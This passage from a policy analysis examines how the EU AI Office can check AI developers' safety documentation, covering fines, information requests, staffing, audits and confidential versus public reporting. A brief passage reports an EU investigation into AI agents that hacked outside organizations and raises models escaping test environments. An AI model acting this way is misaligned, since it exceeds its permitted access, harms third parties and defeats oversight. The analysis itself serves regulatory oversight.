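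Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The percentage is the higher figure once turnover passes €500 million, and a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The official text sets the same limit for every offence on its list, although *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1% for companies that fail to answer a request.

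That list includes intentionally or negligently supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in response to a request. None of the templates has a comparable penalty for weak answers. If officials asked about refusals and A wrote "N/A", the Commission could fine A. On a plain reading, though, this offence covers only answers to a request. To fine A for leaving the refusals out of a report it filed on its own initiative, the Commission would have to show that the omission broke another provision of the Act.

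A company receives the Commission's preliminary findings and has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages. The EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

### The first four months

The European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, and says it may use its formal powers where these are not enough. Such dialogues may well improve a company's documentation, but outsiders would not know whether they had.

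Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent the first formal requests on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, which must be too late, because journalists were reporting on the requests by 26 August.

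One set of requests concerned safety. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the commissioner for technology, Henna Virkkunen, said the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models. The Commission also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. The other set went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

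Accounts differ on how many companies received the questions. Euractiv reported that more than 30 received the copyright questions alone. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, cited a Commission spokesman who said the total was more than 30, across the US, Europe and Asia. Virkkunen later said, in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, that about ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, received the safety questions and about 20 received the copyright ones, which fits the spokesman's total better.

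Each August letter was titled "Simple request for information". According to Euractiv, companies are legally required to answer, but the Commission would send a second request before fining a company for not answering.

Virkkunen also said that the Commission had sent companies guidance on how outside evaluation should work. This guidance could do more for comparability than the questions. If developers gave their evaluators similar access and time, the results would be easier to compare, even if they were reported in different formats.

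In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organizations. The case raises the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test environment. The investigation concerns what happened during the tests, and only indirectly how well the companies documented them.

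As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published any finding about the quality of a developer's documentation, under either the Form or the safety chapter, or to have fined a developer under these rules. Four months is a short time for such cases. Christoph notes that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of gaining similar powers over online platforms, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year.

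### Whether the Office can check what it receives

The value of these powers depends on people who can tell a good answer from a bad one. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported before August that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the Office can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University. Christoph considers the Office badly under-resourced and cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

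The Office can probably read every report, but it will have to choose which claims to test. As a rough estimate, suppose ten developers each release three models a year, and each report contains the 185 answers that STREAM would require for ten tests. Reading all 5,550 answers at 15 minutes each would take about 1,400 hours, which is less than one person's working year. If repeating the tests took the 20 business days per model that the safety chapter suggests, the 30 models would take 600 business days, or nearly a year's work for three expert teams.

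Outside tips could help it choose. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes three channels. The general complaints tool does not accept complaints about model providers' duties, including documentation. Downstream providers have their own channel for those, so the company building an assistant for hospital pharmacists could report that a model's documentation was inadequate. An employee who knew that A had left out its refusals could use the third channel, an anonymous one for whistleblowers. An independent researcher who spotted the same problem would have no obvious place to report it.

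According to Christoph, the Commission has also said it will trust companies that signed the Code more and send more requests to those that did not. This rewards signing, but a signatory's superficial reports might go unnoticed for longer.

### Auditors and voluntary testing in the United States

Regulators can also leave the checking to auditors. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028, so there are no results yet. Annual audits are slow for a developer that releases several models a year, because a model could be on sale for months before an auditor looks at it.

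The value of an audit also depends on what the auditor does. Only confirming that A's report had a section on biology would add little, but re-marking some of the answers could catch grading errors. Suppose A's grader had marked ten of the 200 LabFix answers wrongly. The EU safety chapter's five random samples would probably include none of the ten, but an auditor who re-marked 40 random answers would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one.

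California's AB 1405 concerns the auditors. Their independence matters because a company that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one. The EU's experts, by contrast, answer to the Commission.

The White House finalized a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but withheld the text, so outsiders could not tell which tests the framework covered or whether two companies that followed it had used the same procedure. The government might learn a lot from such tests, but the public could not use them to compare models.

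### The case for confidential filing

Supporters of confidential filing expect developers to give fuller answers to a competent official than to the public, which includes competitors and attackers. Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, find this idea in the structure of the Act, which sends sensitive information to narrower audiences under a duty of confidentiality. Providers submit their documents through EU SEND, a secure platform described by the European Commission. STREAM's attestation rule follows the same principle.

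The rules require more information in confidential filings than in public summaries. But it is not known whether developers answer more fully in private, because no outsider appears to have compared a Safety and Security Model Report with the public report on the same model.

Some evidence suggests that privacy alone is not enough to get companies to answer. Some of the companies that received the August copyright questions had ignored the Commission's earlier informal questions. But ignoring the informal questions carried no penalty, so this is weak evidence of how companies will respond to formal ones.

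Companies can also claim too much secrecy. The Act protects legitimate trade secrets, but Oxford Law Blogs (2025) calls trade secrecy claims a challenge for enforcement. An official has to decide whether a claim is justified, often with less technical knowledge than the company making it.

### The case for public answers

Those who prefer public answers argue that no single reader, however competent, will catch every mistake. The best evidence is that Righetti, and later Reed and colleagues, found important gaps in OpenAI's public reports, and SecureBio's own tests gave a clearer picture of two of the models. None of them had legal power over OpenAI, which is a good reason to doubt that reports become informative only when a regulator checks them.

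The public summaries of training data show how the two kinds of check can work together. Before formal enforcement began, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that Hugging Face had published detailed templates while leading commercial developers offered only broad descriptions. Outsiders could find these gaps because the summaries are public, but they could not have found similar ones in the Form. In August the Commission sent formal requests to developers that had not published a summary. The press coverage may not have caused the requests, and it is too early to tell whether the summaries will improve.

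Publishing a report does not ensure that its answers are consistent or complete. At EMNLP, authors published contradictory checklist answers, and Hugging Face's model cards have been incomplete for years even though users can see them. Readers also need time and skill to check the answers, and they cannot make a developer reply. A regulator is most useful for claims that nobody can check from the text alone, such as whether a developer tested the version of the model it named.

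### What a regulator could publish

The AI Office could publish some of what it learns without revealing any company's secrets. In the hypothetical examples below, ten developers have all reported on LabFix.

| What the Office could publish | Invented example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Completion rate for each field | Seven of the ten reports gave the number of refusals. | Empty answers count as complete unless someone grades them. |
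| How many developers used each method | Five counted refusals as wrong, three left them out and two did not say. | Readers do not learn which method a particular company used. |
| Anonymous range of scores | On the first attempt without tools, the models scored between 38% and 71%. | Readers may be able to identify some of the companies. |
| Redacted reports that describe each omission | "We removed the prompt that got past the model's refusals." | Officials have to review every redaction. |

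The first two would show whether developers were converging on the same procedures, and would probably be compatible with the Act's confidentiality rules. Completion rates would be more useful if the Office graded each answer as absent, vague or specific and published its grading rules.

Anonymous scores need more care because there are few developers. If the Office published all ten scores without names, and nine developers had already published their own, anyone could work out the tenth developer's score. Publishing only a range would reduce this risk, although the highest and lowest scores might still be recognizable.

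In formal proceedings, the European Commission can already ask a company to justify each claim of secrecy, supply a version with the secrets removed, and briefly describe each piece it removed. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. These rules do not apply to ordinary reports, but the Office could ask companies to prepare a public version in the same way. Readers would then know that A had withheld a prompt for safety reasons, and could still see that its model had refused 50 questions.
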